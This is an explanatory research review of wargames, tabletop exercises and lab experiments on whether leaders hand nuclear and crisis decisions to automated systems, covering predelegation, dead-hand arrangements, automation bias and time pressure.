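# When people hand decisions to machines in a crisis: the evidence from wargames, tabletop exercises and experiments

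## What counts as delegating to a machine, and how can a simulation show it?

Delegating to a machine means authorizing an automated system to act without a further human decision. Armed forces already do this with some defensive weapons. The most serious form would be a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Few people can watch real leaders weigh that step, so researchers put other people in the leaders' place in simulated crises and record what they choose.

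Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer designed one such simulation, the International Crisis Wargame, which they describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Four to six players act as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power called Our State. A neighbour, Other State, has stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the territory its own. The cabinet then learns from an intelligence report that Other State has found a way into the networks through which Our State controls its nuclear forces. An attack by that route "cuts off Our State's ability to launch nuclear attacks" for an unknown length of time, and the players' handout adds only that it is "unclear how to mitigate" the weakness. The cabinet can keep the launch decision and trust the links to hold, authorise lower-level commanders to fire if they lose contact, or switch on an automatic response that needs no human order.

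### Machines, commanders and advisers

Only the automatic response counts as delegation to a machine. Predelegation instead authorises lower-level commanders in advance to act if stated conditions arise, and the United States practised it for decades. President Eisenhower's 1957 instructions let the armed forces use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven senior commanders held some launch authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. One plan, Project Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing.

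Predelegation leaves the final decision to a person. An officer who has lost contact with the capital can look at the evidence, conclude that the stated conditions haven't been met, and wait, whereas an automated system acts whenever its inputs match its rule. The officer's discretion also makes an unauthorised launch possible. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who can launch without the president is necessarily able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command.

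Predelegation and automation are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. A "dead hand" is an arrangement, such as the well-known Soviet Perimeter system, that lets nuclear retaliation go ahead after an attack has killed the leadership or cut it off. It may or may not keep a human in the last step, so a team that writes "dead hand" into its plan could mean either. Another team in the International Crisis Wargame planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had its own authority to retaliate. Submarines have crews, so this looks more like predelegation than automation, but a researcher sorting the plans could defend either label. Any count of how often players "automated" depends partly on such judgments.

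In decision support, software recommends or ranks options and a human formally decides. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) expects AI to enter nuclear command mostly in this form, because governments will want to keep the final say over the use of force. Such a system formally delegates nothing, but Rautenbach also cites Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that the human check took as little as 20 seconds and that the operator only confirmed that the target was male. Their testimony remains largely unverified. If it is accurate, the machine made most of the decision even though a human approved every strike.

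Unnoticed deference differs from delegation because nobody chose to hand anything over. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, warn that keeping a human in the process may not stop an AI adviser from "effectively running the show". This can happen through automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice even though they could have caught the error. A game that records only formal transfers of authority will miss this deference. To find it, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without the machine's advice.

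Military writers usually describe these arrangements by where the human stands in the "loop" of choosing a target and attacking it. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has three categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) sets out:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. The crew of a Reaper drone, for example, picks the target and fires the missile.
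- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can engage by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The Phalanx gun on US warships can track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, and the crew can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for radar signals and dives on the source.

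These categories depend mainly on the operator's role, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and no agreed international definition exists. Technical sophistication does not determine the category. The Harpy dates from the last century and needs no human once it is in flight, whereas a far more capable language model that only advises a general leaves a human in the loop. The American wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, some software now classed as decision support would count as a weapon.

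A human "on the loop" can veto a machine's actions only while they can reach the machine. If the link fails, the human is out of the loop, even though nobody decided that they should be. This is a particular weakness for a cabinet worried about its communications, because it would lose its veto in the very situation it was worried about.

### Always and never

The networks under threat in the wargame are called NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the main parts. Satellites and radars give early warning of an attack. Command systems assemble the information for leaders and transmit the leaders' instructions. Missile crews, bombers and submarines must be able to receive an order, check that it is genuine and report back.

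Nuclear weapons must always fire when a legitimate authority orders it, and must never fire otherwise. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, takes this "always/never dilemma" from a 1992 book by the political scientist Peter Feaver and gives examples of how meeting each demand can undermine the other. Predelegation shortens the time a state needs to respond, but it makes unwanted use more likely because it removes layers of authorisation. Strict central oversight guards against unwanted use, but it slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to a first strike, including one that kills the leadership. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, a degree of civilian control far beyond what conventional weapons require, and some of the measures that secure it make the other two harder to reconcile.

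Every nuclear state must at some point give usable weapons to the people who would fire them. States settle the dilemma differently, and Arceneaux thinks the important difference is whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis or only late in one. He places Russia and North Korea among the states that do it early in a crisis, and China among those that wait until late. On his account, waiting is the safest policy for avoiding escalation, but a state that waits risks being unable to answer a first strike. Handing weapons over early in a crisis loosens control just as uncertainty becomes pervasive. The wargame puts its players at that same stage of a crisis.

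An automatic response goes as far as possible toward "always", because it needs no working link to the leader and no officer can hesitate over it. But sensors and software alone must then ensure "never", and Lindsay warns that weapons rigged to trigger automatically are more likely to go off inadvertently. He also notes that an intruder in such a system could disconnect the sensors, preventing retaliation, or trigger it by mistake. So a cabinet that automates because it fears hackers may still be vulnerable to them, through the machine that replaces the link carrying the order.

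Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes make these networks more efficient but can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, presumably because the networks then depend on a few points that an enemy could knock out.

### What a simulation can measure

There is very little historical evidence to check any of this against. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so, as the British defence official Michael Quinlan observed in the epigraph to *Evidence of the unthinkable*, there is no later data on how events might run if someone did. Governments keep their decisions about launch authority mostly secret, and Feaver and Geers could not establish from public sources whether any American predelegation still exists. There is also no collection of cyberattacks on NC3 to analyse. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International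 Relations research*, recommend games for subjects like this, where events are rare and evidence is hard to observe. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, a largely admiring review of their work, sensibly cautions that games are expensive, that their results are hard to carry over to the real world, and that a scholar who has real data should use it.

That work defines a wargame as having human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. Its strength is that researchers can watch a group argue its way to a decision, and the written plans, surveys and facilitators' notes record some of the reasons. It can't show that the same people would decide the same way with real cities at stake, and Tecott calls that step "still a leap". Umpires, who rule on what each move achieves, can also steer a game in the direction they want. Schneider and colleagues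 avoided this by having no umpires' rulings and no live opponent. Every team faces the same two situations, whatever it does in the first, so the teams can be compared. But players never face the consequences of their choices, and those consequences are part of what is supposed to make a wargame realistic.

A tabletop exercise is looser, a guided discussion of a scenario, usually without scoring. Chivvis and Kavanagh brought together technology and regional experts to discuss an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and gave them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked before they would rely on its advice. Such exercises are good at revealing considerations the organisers had not thought of, but they cannot show how common a reaction is or what caused it, because they involve only one group and one conversation.

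In a survey experiment, people read different versions of a short scenario and answer questions about it. Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, for example, asked about retaliation after an adversary's weapon had killed Americans by accident, and varied whether the weapon was AI-enabled or had only a human operator. Researchers can survey many people cheaply this way and isolate the effect of one feature at a time. But respondents typically answer alone, in minutes, with nobody to object, and they report what they think they would do. Laboratory experiments measure behaviour more directly. Researchers give someone a task and a machine's advice, some of it wrong, and record whether the person follows it. This can reveal deference that the person would never report, but the tasks are usually small and very different from a decision about war.

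Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about causes in any of these formats. If teams could choose whether to play with a vulnerable network, nervous teams might choose differently from bold ones, and any later difference in their plans might reflect temperament rather than the network. Random assignment spreads temperament, age and expertise evenly across the groups on average, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance points to the thing the researchers varied, called the "treatment". The International Crisis Wargame has four groups. One can attack the enemy's NC3 and has a weakness in its own, one has only the means of attack, one has only the weakness, and the control group has neither. Every team receives a handout on both the means of attack and the weakness, even if it reads only "no vulnerability", so that no group is influenced by getting an extra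 briefing.

Random assignment makes groups comparable more reliably when there are many participants, and games rarely have many. The wargame's 115 teams come to about 29 per group if they divide evenly, so one team choosing differently changes its group's percentage by more than three points. Random assignment also doesn't make the players resemble heads of government.

A game can influence policy without a control group. In Proud Prophet, a top-secret American game of 1983 that had none, several hundred people played out a war between NATO and the Soviet Union around the clock for twelve days. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, secretly made the top decisions through stand-ins, guided by NATO's existing doctrine. Limited nuclear strikes failed to make the Soviet side stop, and the game ended with half a billion dead. According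 to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, Weinberger and Vessey afterwards discarded several strategic ideas, including early nuclear use and launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors report an incoming attack). The Pentagon has withheld the findings in the official report, so this account of the game's influence rests largely on participants' recollections.

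A cabinet might choose the automatic response because it fears that its orders won't get through or will come too late. It may distrust the officers who would carry them out, or want the enemy to believe that retaliation is certain. It may also think the machine will judge better than people under pressure, or worry that the other side has already automated and will move first. A cabinet can have several of these motives at once, and an experiment can separate only the ones its designers thought to vary.

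## What do players do when they learn that their command links may fail?

Players mostly become more careful. No team in the International Crisis Wargame cited fear for its command links as a reason to use nuclear weapons, and many players with a vulnerable network said the weakness had held them back. But some teams with vulnerable networks also planned to retaliate even without a working link to the capital, by authorising officers in advance or, possibly, by leaving the launch to a machine. Schneider and colleagues count such plans among their most worrying results, though there is little published evidence on how many teams made them or what the teams meant.

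### How the game worked

The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as Our State's cabinet for about three hours. Our State and Other State are closely matched, with advanced economies, strong conventional forces, and nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario, Other State has taken over the Gray Region, the border territory where it stirred up the uprising, and threatens to defend the region by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the second, Other State invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using them first.

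The Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview*, the script for running the game, allots players five minutes to read their two handouts before they choose roles. Teams with the vulnerability read that Other State had an "exploit", a way to break in through a flaw in the network, and judged that the attack "would have a high probability of success". The attack would be "relatively covert", though Our State might be able to trace it in the long run. Teams with an exploit read almost the same description with the two countries reversed. Thirty teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, 27 had only the exploit, 29 had only the vulnerability and 29 had neither.

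This scenario is a deliberate worst case. Schneider and colleagues concede that such a powerful cyberattack is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a very centralised network with few backups. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave, so they wanted a threat strong enough that a null result would be informative. The players had a much stronger reason to bypass their network than a real cabinet probably would, which limits what the results can show about automation.

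How realistic the threat is depends on the network's structure. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) uses percolation theory, which describes how networks break down as they lose nodes. A network with many small nodes and many paths between them, like the internet, can keep working after losing many nodes, while one with a few large hubs and few paths can collapse after losing a handful. Governments deliberately keep the number of nuclear command nodes small so that a rogue officer or politician can't start a war, and they accept that this makes the network somewhat more fragile. Schneider also thinks these nodes are the hardest to break into, because an attacker would need to reach the cables physically or intercept encrypted signals.

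Each team had 50 minutes to write its plan for the first scenario and 30 for the second. On the form, the team described its course of action, marked which of sixteen listed actions it would take, described the outcome it hoped for, and ranked its objectives. Players who couldn't agree could decide by majority vote. Facilitators were not allowed to comment on the choices. When players asked about something the materials didn't cover, the facilitator told them to use their best judgment. Teams presumably got the same answer if they asked how often an automatic launch system would fire by mistake.

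After each scenario, players had 15 minutes to fill in a survey individually. One question, in the Hoover Institution's *Group 1 Questions (NC3 Access/Vulnerabilities)*, was what role the enemy's ability to attack the NC3 had played in the group's plan. Players could tick more than one answer. The options were no effect, an incentive to use or not to use nuclear force, conventional force or cyber operations, and "Other". None mentioned predelegation or automation, so a player whose team had chosen either could record it in this question only under "Other".

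About 71 percent of the players were American, 73 percent were men, and 56 percent had at least fifteen years' professional experience. Indian and Pakistani experts played in Thailand, naval officers in Norway and Argentina, and nuclear specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. The eighty players at Stanford included diplomats and people from Google, according to the Hoover Institution, and a former head of state took part online. Only 16 percent of the players had nuclear expertise, but that may matter less than it seems. Schneider said in The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that experts in cyber operations and in nuclear weapons played the crises much like everyone else and differed mainly in the details. The players also seem to have understood the scenario. In one online session, 97.5 percent answered comprehension questions correctly,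 compared with 73 percent of people who were given the same material as a survey.

### Alert, restraint and nuclear use

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions and used their forces defensively. A third put their nuclear forces on alert, raising their readiness to fire, but no team used a nuclear weapon. The teams' plans for the second scenario were much more violent. Of these plans, 85 percent included air attacks and 81 percent included nuclear alerts, but only 9 percent included nuclear use. Because 20 of the 115 teams played only the first scenario, that 9 percent represents eight or nine teams.

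All of them had an exploit. The differences between the groups look like this:

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | had none |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | had none |

In the second scenario, almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to. If fear of losing contact with the weapons had pushed cabinets toward using them early, the vulnerability-only teams should have been the most likely to go on alert. The differences in alerts in the first scenario are small, about three teams per group, but they don't support that explanation either.

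Schneider and colleagues attribute the pattern to the confidence that teams gained from having a cyber exploit. This confidence encouraged teams to plan "counterforce" campaigns, attacks meant to disable the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Going on nuclear alert then made sense as preparation for the enemy's reply. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in writing. Twenty relied on the cyber exploit, nineteen combined it with air strikes or other attacks, and four did not use it.

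Being vulnerable themselves made some teams more cautious about using their exploit, but only while the stakes were low. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the exploit-only teams used it, compared with roughly half that share of the teams that were also vulnerable. By the second scenario that caution had gone, and some vulnerable teams attacked because they were vulnerable. One team wrote that it had to assume the enemy had compromised its NC3, so it would attack the enemy's NC3 "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack".

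The vulnerability had the opposite effect on decisions about nuclear weapons. Among players on vulnerability-only teams, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it had led to nuclear restraint. One of these teams wrote that it must "avoid nuclear war if possible as they have access to our C3". Only one vulnerable team had a majority of players who said the vulnerability gave them a reason to use nuclear weapons, and that team also had an exploit. Theories of war had led Schneider to expect escalation. In a podcast interview, Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she recalled being baffled at first that uncertainty about cyberattacks instead made players confused and anxious, and slowed them down.

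Some of this restraint seems to come from doubt that the weapons would work rather than from prudence. Asked why the team hadn't used them, one player answered, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". Another reported doubts about whether the country's deterrent was real. The survey grouped these players with those who had decided that nuclear war was a bad idea, though their reasons were quite different. A cabinet that holds fire because its order might not arrive has good reason to look for another way to get the order through. So the restraint in the survey isn't evidence against a wish to predelegate or automate, since the same worry could easily produce both.

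### Who received the authority to launch?

Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to predelegation, or even to automation, to cancel out the vulnerability, but they don't say how many teams did either. Their results by group cover only nuclear alert, nuclear use and use of the exploit, so we can't tell what share of vulnerable teams automated, or whether teams with a sound network did so less often. The evidence is what the teams wrote, from which Schneider and colleagues quote four plans and one survey answer.

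The clearest plan gave the authority to people. A team in the first scenario, with both an exploit and a vulnerability, wanted to take part of its nuclear force off the network by "delegating authority to lower level commanders". These officers would retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the NC3, and the team would tell Other State about the arrangement. This is predelegation with an alarmingly low threshold, since a cyberattack that killed nobody could trigger nuclear retaliation. If their command link failed, the officers would also have to judge whether the cause was an attack or a fault, without being able to ask their superiors.

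A vulnerability-only team in the second scenario planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" and to stress that striking first would get the enemy killed as well. "Dead hand" could mean a machine or people, though "orders" suggests crews who carry them out. The team had half an hour and may not have distinguished between the two.

The most likely case of delegation to a machine comes from another vulnerability-only team, which would "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level". Schneider and colleagues take this to mean autonomous launch, which is a natural reading. But the sentence is garbled, and "autonomous" can also describe a military unit that operates by itself once someone has switched off the network, which fits the word "disabling" rather well.

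The fourth plan was to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority. The team had a vulnerability in its own NC3 and no exploit against the enemy's, but it planned to cut off the enemy's NC3 anyway. The quotation calls the sites' authority "[autonomic]". Square brackets normally mark an editor's change, so the one word that hints at automation may not be exactly what the team wrote, and the plan is probably predelegation. The sites could launch after a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war". The plan calls both retaliation, but if the enemy had used only conventional weapons, a launch under the second condition would be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war, by a local crew that had decided for itself that the war was lost.

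In a survey answer, one player wrote that the vulnerability had "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command", along with a move from digital to analogue systems. Devolution hands authority to people, but autonomy might mean handing it to either people or machines. Moving to analogue systems instead leaves the decision with the leader and replaces the equipment that carries it.

So two of the four quoted plans gave authority to people, one clearly and one probably. Of the other two, one is unclear and one may describe a machine. None of the four describes sensors and software that would launch without a crew. Schneider and colleagues had all the plans and may have seen clearer examples, but they would probably have quoted the clearest. Their replication files are public, so someone could sort the plans again using a rule fixed in advance, with "unclear" as one of the categories.

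Schneider wrote in 2026 that states without a secure means of retaliation may resort to more nuclear alerts and to "pre-delegation of authorities and capabilities to deployed weapons platforms". Her wording describes the four plans better than the claim that players removed the human from the loop.

Predelegation is therefore the better-supported finding, though even that may depend on how a game introduces the idea. Schneider has since run a successor game about a disputed island. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* lists two sets of treatments for it, one on the structure of early-warning networks and one on cyber weaknesses in the nuclear platforms. The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game* (2023), includes a sample plan in which a cabinet has "pre-delegated launch authority to the platform commanders". Any count of predelegation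 in that game will have to allow for the organisers having suggested it.

### Overconfidence or a reasonable gamble?

Schneider and colleagues think that players who were unsure how badly the enemy had compromised their network replaced that uncertainty with "a (perhaps misplaced) certainty in autonomous nuclear launch decisions". Other behaviour in the game gives this some support. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although their handout said it was unclear how. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway, and often made it central. Players who assumed they had a working cyberweapon might also have assumed that an autonomous launch system would never make mistakes.

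Some of the players' apparent overconfidence may just be attention to the wording, because the two handouts differed slightly. Our State's exploit "has a high probability of success", but for the enemy's exploit, players had only an intelligence report of the enemy's own estimate. A careful reader would trust the first claim more, and would also notice that "unclear how to mitigate" does not mean that mitigation is impossible.

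In their predictions for the game, Schneider and colleagues listed predelegation and automation by vulnerable teams as signs that uncertainty breeds fear, but they then interpreted the same choices as signs of confidence. Both could be true, because teams might have acted out of fear and chosen these remedies out of overconfidence. But none of the quoted plans expresses trust in a machine's reliability or even mentions it. The game never made players deal with unreliable machines either, because nothing they wrote could lead to a false alarm.

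A small calculation helps to show how much overconfidence the choice requires. Suppose a cabinet is deciding whether to switch on an automatic response for one crisis. Let *a* be the chance of a nuclear attack, *q* the chance that the order to retaliate then fails to get through, and *B* the loss from that failed retaliation. Relying on the link carries an expected loss of *a·q·B*. The machine removes this loss, if it always fires when it should. But when no attack comes, which has a chance of 1 − *a*, the machine may launch falsely with chance *f*, at a loss of *C*. Automation pays if

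*a·q·B* > (1 − *a*)*·f·C*

To illustrate with invented numbers, if *a* = 0.02, *q* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.001, the left side is 0.01 × *B* and the right side is 0.00098 × *C*. Automation is then the better choice only if a false launch is less than about ten times as bad as a failed retaliation. A false launch is probably much worse than that, because it starts a nuclear war that might never have happened, whereas retaliation comes after an attack and cannot restore the cities already destroyed.

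In the second scenario, the players have read that the enemy is considering a nuclear strike and expects its attack on their network to succeed. Suppose a team puts *a* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.9. With the same *f*, automation is now the better choice as long as a false launch is less than about 390 times as bad as a failed retaliation. A team that believed its briefing could therefore favor automation while fully accepting that machines make mistakes. Misplaced certainty would mean treating *f* as zero, and the published plans don't show whether any team did. To find out, researchers could ask players how likely they think a false launch is, or give half the vulnerable teams a stated error rate and see whether fewer of them automate.

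### What the calculation leaves out

If an intruder who cuts the command link can also blind the sensors, the automatic response may fail to launch after a real attack. In the first example, automation is worthwhile as long as a false launch is no more than ten times as bad as a failed retaliation. If the machine misses a quarter of attacks, that limit falls to about five times.

Officers with predelegated launch authority can also act when the link is broken, and on this arithmetic they are the better choice if they would launch by mistake less often than the machine. Repairing the link also helps, because cutting *q* from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the limit to about two. The risk *f* covers only a single crisis, but a machine left on afterwards could still launch by mistake during years when an attack is very unlikely.

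People can also cause false launches, so *f* should be the machine's error rate minus the human rate. The human rate may be low. Schneider writes that the record so far suggests people are overly cautious about nuclear false alarms. In a podcast with Texas National Security Review, she describes sitting watch as a young lieutenant in South Korea in the early 2000s, responsible for calling the general if the North attacked. When a track appeared to be coming south, a more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors were working at that time of day and that they tended to malfunction in particular ways. She could ignore that part of the picture and still believe the rest. She thinks that with the number of sensors in use today, she would have to believe everything or nothing. If she is right, human operators are losing some of what makes them safer than a machine.

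The largest omission is that the formula treats the chance of attack as fixed. An enemy who knows that cutting the links won't prevent retaliation has less reason to attack. An enemy who fears a false launch may have more reason to strike first. To include this, let *A* be the loss from the attack itself, and let the chance of attack be *a*₀ without the machine and *a*₁ with it. Automation then pays if

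(*a*₀ − *a*₁)*·A* + *a*₀*·q·B* > (1 − *a*₁)*·f·C*

This example uses the first set of invented numbers again and assumes that an attack and a false launch are each a hundred times as bad as a failed retaliation. If the machine leaves the chance of attack at 2 percent, its expected harm is nearly ten times its expected benefit. If it lowers that chance to 1.9 percent, it can be expected to do more good than harm, while raising it to 2.1 percent makes the net harm even greater. Whether automation is worthwhile can therefore depend on a tenth of a percentage point, and no cabinet could estimate the chance of a nuclear attack that precisely.

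Several players seem to have had this effect in mind. Two of the four quoted plans include telling the other side about the arrangement, and the "dead hand" team apparently wanted the enemy to understand that a first strike would be suicidal. Schneider and colleagues note that such plans could reduce the enemy's confidence in its exploit. These teams may have cared more about preventing an attack than about getting an order through after one.

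## Does a shortage of time make people hand over the decision?

No crisis game seems to have tested this by giving some teams less time than others. Teams in the International Crisis Wargame had less time to plan for the second scenario than for the first, but the second was also far more dangerous, so the effect of time can't be isolated. Laboratory experiments do vary the time, and in some of them people in a hurry rely more on a machine's advice, though that is still far from letting the machine decide.

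### The argument from shrinking warning

The argument is that faster and stealthier weapons shorten the warning of an attack so much that leaders can't deliberate before the weapons land, and that leaders therefore arrange in advance for a machine to respond.

Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) makes the strongest case for an American system of this kind. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A RAND engineer quoted in the paper says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Lowther and McGiffin consider stealthy cruise missiles a more immediate worry because Russia already has them and their low, winding routes are hard to track. An enemy could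 use these missiles to knock out parts of the NC3 network before the main attack.

Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, pick the matching response and order it. They stress that this goes well beyond a dead man's switch, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. The president would still deliberate, but in peacetime and without time pressure. The system would take over judging whether an attack is real and what kind it is, and a mistake in that judgment could start a war.

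Showing that warning times are shrinking would require flight and detection times for weapons that an enemy could bring within range. The six-minute figure depends heavily on distance. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes, so an enemy would have to launch it from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the target. That is possible for Washington, which is close to the Atlantic, but not every attack would start that close.

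The claim about deliberation requires both that leaders can't decide before impact and that a decision after impact would come too late. If enough submarines and mobile missiles survive, and an order can still reach them, the president can retaliate an hour or a day later. Lowther and McGiffin list this as an alternative to automation, saying the United States could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways and plan to absorb a first strike. They object that this means accepting the deaths of many Americans and probably heavy damage to the command network. But an automatic launch wouldn't stop the incoming missiles either, so it would save those lives only if the prospect of it deterred the attack.

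They consider two other responses. The United States could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, or it could station missiles close to its rivals so that they also have only minutes of warning, in the hope of pushing everyone toward arms control. Someone who accepts that warning time is dangerously short therefore has at least four policies to choose from. To show that short warning leads to automation in particular, researchers would have to find that leaders with less time choose it more often than similar leaders with more time, when the alternatives are also available.

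The historical record gives little support to the idea that a shortage of time makes people hand over the decision. The United States kept a human in charge of the launch decision even as warning fell from hours to 15 minutes. The Soviet Union did build Perimeter, though that system may have relieved its leaders of the need to hurry. Lowther and McGiffin would presumably reply that American officials still thought they had enough time, and that six minutes is different. People may well hand over the decision once time gets short enough, but nobody has measured how short that is.

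They are also more doubtful in the article than its title suggests. They write that AI "is no panacea" and that a machine can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learned the board game Go. They think AI is best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose among prepared options, which would ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". They say they care less about whether the United States builds the system than about getting planners to admit that decision time is shrinking.

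### What happened in exercises

On April 10, 2025, more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* contains the materials they used. Groups discussed four scenarios, which differed in how far states had built AI into their nuclear networks and how well international rules restrained them. In "AI Arms Race", states deploy AI in ways that "compress decision timelines". In "Human-Controlled Stability", states keep AI out of the important decisions, but some analysts fear a "silent drift toward automated dependencies" when a crisis leaves little time.

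The organisers wrote these pressures into the scenarios and asked participants not to "fight the scenario", so any group that agreed that haste leads to automation was accepting a premise it had been given. Participants discussed risks, safeguards and unintended consequences, but nobody had to choose a launch policy under a time limit. The exercise is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence. Lowther and McGiffin treat automation as a response to fast weapons, whereas in the arms-race scenario AI is itself a cause of the shortage of time. If one state uses it to speed up detection and targeting, its rival has less time to react and more reason to automate.

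The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), its own account of the day, includes no finding about delegation. But the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, said its work had shown that NC3 operators are reluctant to build in powerful new capabilities because they distrust them and doubt the quality of the data. These operators know the time problem well, so their reluctance is mild evidence against the idea that a shortage of time pushes people toward machines. Reiner still expects AI to "seep into" warning, intelligence and planning over time. If he is right, the human share of the decision could shrink without anyone choosing to automate it.

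A second exercise, in the Rocky Mountains in July 2025, brought together leaders of AI companies and former senior officials. According to the description that opens the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), confusion grew as the organisers added complications and pushed AI tools deeper into the decision-making. This is one person's impression, but it fits poorly with the hope that AI will give leaders back some of their lost time.

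Chivvis and Kavanagh also conclude that AI advice could slow down a crisis decision, based partly on an exercise and partly on argument. In their Taiwan workshop, the experts questioned how the imaginary AI assistant worked and wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room, both of which take time. But Chivvis and Kavanagh don't say how many experts took part, and they had no second group working without the assistant, so they couldn't measure any delay.

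Chivvis and Kavanagh's other reasons are closer to informed speculation. AI produces more material for leaders to check. Leaders may also have to work out whether a person or a machine is behind an adversary's moves. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, and they suggest that public anger over such a video could limit the White House's options even after it was exposed as fake.

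A leader in a hurry can ignore advice that takes time to check, or accept it unchecked. Chivvis and Kavanagh think leaders would probably be reluctant to hand over the final decision, but expect strong pressure to go along with the machine when time is short. One of their experts compared the situation to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Part of the delay surely came from nobody having seen the assistant before. Officials who had trained with such a system would already have asked their questions, and might then use it quickly and with less scrutiny.

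Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game on July 18, 2025, in which one team of officers at the US Army War College could consult a real system. This was Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan and got one that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team saw the flaw thirty minutes into play, yet one member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because it corrected the plan so late.

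Wilcox and Metcalf blame automation bias and anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later thinking. They don't include haste in their explanation, and the players had enough time to find the mistake. The article's only countdown is in its fictional opening, where an AI system gives an officer sixty seconds to authorise an attack. In another exercise that month, students responding to a Chinese cyberattack settled on a policy far less aggressive than the machine's first suggestion. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the two episodes support different conclusions.

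### Experiments with a clock

The largest effect of time pressure comes from a study that used logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 Americans online to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules. Some saw a 60-second timer for each alien and others saw none. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time. "Overreliance" meant giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. Overreliance rose from 41 percent without the timer to 59 percent with it among people who saw the recommendation before answering, but only from 36 to 44 percent among people who had to give their own answer first.

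Relying on the AI worked fairly well for these people. With the timer, those who saw the recommendation first took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, and their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Without any AI, the timer cut the score from 0.66 to 0.51. The measure of overreliance is also a little crude, because it counts people who would have picked the same wrong medicine without the AI, and people make more mistakes of their own when hurried.

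In an earlier version of the experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. The figure rose from 51 to 56 percent, which could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the timer kept working the same way after it disappeared. If officials behave similarly, training them to use a machine at speed could affect how they use it in a slow crisis.

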